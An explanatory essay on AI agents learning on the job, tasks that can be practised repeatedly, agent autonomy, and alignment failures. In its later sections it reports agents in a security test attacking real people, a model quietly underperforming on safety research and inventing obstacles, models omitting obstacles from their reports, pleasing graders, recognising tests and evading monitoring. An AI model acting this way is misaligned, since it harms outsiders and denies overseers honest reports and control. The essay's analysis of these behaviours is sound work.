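New employees often contribute little for months while they learn how a company works. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026), Patel argues that agents' fixed parameters are a serious obstacle to this kind of learning. Patel also gives the best reply, which is that if a model's context (the text it can take in at once) becomes long enough, it could hold everything an employee would have learned in six months. The model would then not need to change its parameters.

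This looks feasible on a rough calculation. Someone who hears and reads 30,000 words on each of 125 working days takes in about 5 million tokens. Some current models accept 1 million tokens, so the context window would have to grow about fivefold, or more if it also had to hold images and the agent's own reasoning.

Patel doubts that fitting all the text into a model's context is enough. He quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that a model may perform worse in long contexts if developers train it on short ones. If skill on short tasks doesn't carry over fully to long ones, Patel sees less reason to expect it to carry over to something as different as running a business. He also argues that people compress what they learn, which helps them apply it to new cases. A context that stores every word of six months' work lacks that advantage, and developers can't keep extending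 it as millions of users add their own experience.

Patel also complains about waste. He estimates that AI companies use 30 to 50% of their computing power to answer users, and that almost none of those interactions improve the model. Yet companies can find out what their customers need and which mistakes the model makes in real workplaces only when people use it. Patel compares the model to a brilliant graduate student who has read endless case studies but never had an internship.

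Tests of learning within a context give mixed results. Epoch AI had models play a complex board game, Earthborne Rangers, 30 times. In the July 2026 result, summarised in Epoch AI's *The future of AI*, the models did not improve with practice and scored far below expert players. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes this as little evidence of learning from experience.

GPT-6 Astra, released two months later, did very well on a different test, ARC-AGI-3, in which players must discover the rules of unfamiliar puzzle environments. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, Astra scored 99.9% and needed about half as many actions per level as people did. That score depended on OpenAI's own supporting software, and it fell to 62.7% with the benchmark's standard version. The organisers also note that closed puzzles with fixed rules don't resemble the open-ended real world.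 Together, the two tests suggest that models can quickly work out a compact set of rules, which is a lesser ability than improving at a job over months.

More text and more connections don't by themselves let a model learn after its release. Larger models may make better use of a long context, so the reply Patel describes could be right. If it is wrong, developers will need to let models change their parameters while in use, despite the problem this creates for certification.

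### Checkable tasks that resist training

Patel's argument also explains why agents stay weak at some jobs whose results are easy to check, such as placing an online order or filing a tax return. By his account, models had learned to use ordinary websites and applications much more slowly than to program.

Reinforcement learning needs many attempts at the same task from the same starting point. For a programming task, a developer can make a thousand identical copies of a project and let a thousand agents work on them at once. Nobody can do that with a real shop's checkout page, because the shop will detect and block the automated visitors. Patel calls a task that allows this kind of repetition "grindable".

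Suppose a model needs 10,000 attempts to learn a skill. If each attempt takes an hour and a thousand copies run in parallel, the training takes ten hours. If the skill is making a new company profitable and each attempt takes two years, the attempts add up to 20,000 years of running companies with real customers and money. Markets would also change between attempts, and a single result after two years gives very little evidence about which of a thousand earlier decisions were right.

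Developers can build copies of popular websites and applications, but they cannot build a faithful copy of an election or a court case. Patel expects computer use to improve quickly once agents can build copies of websites and applications themselves. It has improved since he wrote. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating computer programs, at about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% at about 75 minutes for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

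For tasks that can't be practiced repeatedly, such as those involving elections, the companies are betting that practice on millions of repeatable tasks will produce a general ability to solve problems. There is some evidence that skills spread this way. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% at controlling a simulated two-armed robot, compared with 27.6% for Fable 5.1, and that it improved even on tasks it had never explicitly trained for. But a simulated robot is still a repeatable environment, so this result is only weak evidence about tasks involving elections.

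One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* describes a test closer to the kind of job Patel has in mind. Fable 5.2 was asked to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes of the user's time a month. The model considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that would tell equipment sellers about parks and water projects before they went out to bid. It read public agendas from 201 city and county governments to write the first issues, and it also produced a marketing plan and set a price. This is an impressive start, but it will take a year to find out whether the business makes money, and that delay makes such skills hard to train.

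### Permission and supervision

People decide how much an agent may do without approval, and some already allow a great deal. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it advised programmers to pick a task they would expect to take a week, let the model question them about it, switch on "auto mode" and come back in the morning. thezvi quotes the advice in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Auto mode lets the agent work without asking a person to approve each step. In a later demonstration, which Hindustan Times also describes, one Anthropic engineer asked Fable 5.2 for a prototype operating system. The model coordinated more than 1,000 subordinate agents for eight days, taking more steps than one engineer could have approved individually, and produced a system that starts up on a laptop.

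OpenAI's figures show the same change in daily work. Its agents' combined working time rose to about 46 hours per researcher per day. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of researchers were running at least four agents at once, and over a tenth at least 16. The researchers cannot be following every step, though they may well check the results.

Whether to check an agent's work depends on what a mistake would cost. Suppose a check costs $50 and always finds a mistake that would otherwise cost $1,000. Checking pays for itself if more than 5% of the work contains such a mistake. If the mistake would cost $100,000, the threshold falls to 0.05%. A company could sensibly stop checking an agent's draft charts but keep checking every change it makes to customers' accounts, even though the same model does both.

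More capable models make fewer mistakes, which shifts this balance towards independence. They also produce more work to check. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. That gives the company a strong reason to review less, whether or not the agents are reliable enough.

Claude leads 26% of AI research and development at Anthropic and takes some part in over 90%, by the company's own measure. Yet it carried out no type of task there with full autonomy. An agent's help can be extremely valuable without any independence. In OpenAI's survey of 101 research staff, the typical respondent would have given up 40% of their team for three months to keep their programming agents.

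### Acting as intended

An agent that can work well alone may also do things nobody wanted. On 28 July 2026, security staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, noticed unusual data leaving its systems. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that some agents in a routine test of hacking ability had taken sustained action against real people and organisations outside the test. AISI had given them access to the open internet and switched off some safety filters to learn the worst the models could do.

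AISI counted 19 instances, according to Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*. The agents ran on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a publicly developed software project. AISI knows of no resulting harm.

Unusual conditions explain part of what happened. Cyber Daily reports that AISI had set up some tasks wrongly, leaving them with no apparent solution, which pushed the agents towards more extreme methods. The testers had also assumed they did not need to tell the models to avoid deceiving people. A company using the same models with all their safeguards might never see anything similar. But impossible tasks and missing instructions are common in ordinary work, and employees usually stop and ask when they encounter them.

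A model capable enough to understand that such an attack is wrong may still carry it out. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, published in October, describes what happened when AISI researchers replayed the situation and told Mythos 5 that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The model attacked just as often, yet when they asked it separately, it often said that attacking would be harmful. Mythos 5 could therefore already make the right judgement, and more knowledge would not have helped. It lacked a reliable link between that judgement and its actions, which ability tests don't measure.

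A model can also fail to do what people intend by doing less than it can. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026), OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra matched programming tasks that differed in their stated purpose. Astra completed about 16% of the graded items when the stated purpose was to make AI more capable, and about 10% when it was to make AI safer. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles without telling anyone, and OpenAI's monitoring systems mostly missed this. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts. OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of these tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitoring. A supervisor can respond to a refusal but has no reason to suspect a problem when the model quietly weakens its work.

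### Whether more capable models behave better

Some kinds of unwanted conduct have become rarer as models have improved. AISI found that newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5 in the replayed situation. OpenAI measured how often models went beyond their authorized target in a security test. The rate was 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol without OpenAI's product safeguards, and 0% for GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 matches or outperforms the company's recent models on most measures of alignment.

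But GPT-6 Astra also covertly did worse on safety research, while GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no such gap. The more capable model behaved better on one measure and worse on another. The underperformance grew during reinforcement learning, so the training that makes agents more capable can also change their behavior in ways the developer did not intend. OpenAI's safety report, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, found that the still more capable GPT-6.2 Astra was similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work.

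In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi writes that the model solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wanted, and that it is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. This is a reviewer's impression, based mostly on users' reactions, but it fits the known risk that reinforcement learning teaches a model to satisfy its grader.

The improvements are also hard to trust because models increasingly detect when they are being tested. The newer Claude models that attacked less in AISI's replays also wrote more often that they were being tested, and OpenAI saw more signs of test awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

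Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real situations but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 90% of tests, it will misbehave in 1% of all tests. If its successor behaves no better in real use but recognises 99% of tests, the measured rate falls to 0.1%, which would look to the developer like a tenfold improvement. Nobody has shown that this happened with the recent models, and some of their improvement may well be real. But as models get better at recognising tests, a low rate of misconduct in a test becomes weaker evidence of how an unsupervised agent will behave.

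People can also monitor agents in real use by checking their actions and reading their written reasoning. OpenAI reported a step back here too, because GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring of its reasoning in some tests. Anthropic warns, in a report on automated AI research described in The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, that rare misalignment could compound if AI systems build their own successors with less and less human involvement. Each generation would then help shape how the next one behaves, and people would understand the results less well.

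### Delegated work and self-chosen goals

Nearly all of this evidence concerns delegated work, in which a person chose the goal. An engineer asked for the operating system, and the newsletter's author asked for a business that would earn $20,000. AISI's agents used methods that nobody had approved, but they were still trying to complete the test they had been given. For this reason, Waseem Ahmed, an engineer quoted by IT Brief UK, objects to the description "AI went rogue" and sees the incident as a result of pursuing a goal.

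The distinction is clear for a narrow task and gets less clear as the instructions become vaguer. An agent asked to fix a bug has few decisions to make, but one asked to make money has to choose the product, the customers and the price. These choices are goals too, though they serve a larger one that a person set. An agent could in this way come to make most of a business's decisions without having chosen to run one.

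OpenAI's finding about safety research comes closest here to an exception. Something other than its instructions affected how well GPT-6 Astra carried them out, and the model concealed this, although it did not adopt a project of its own. OpenAI has not found the exact cause.
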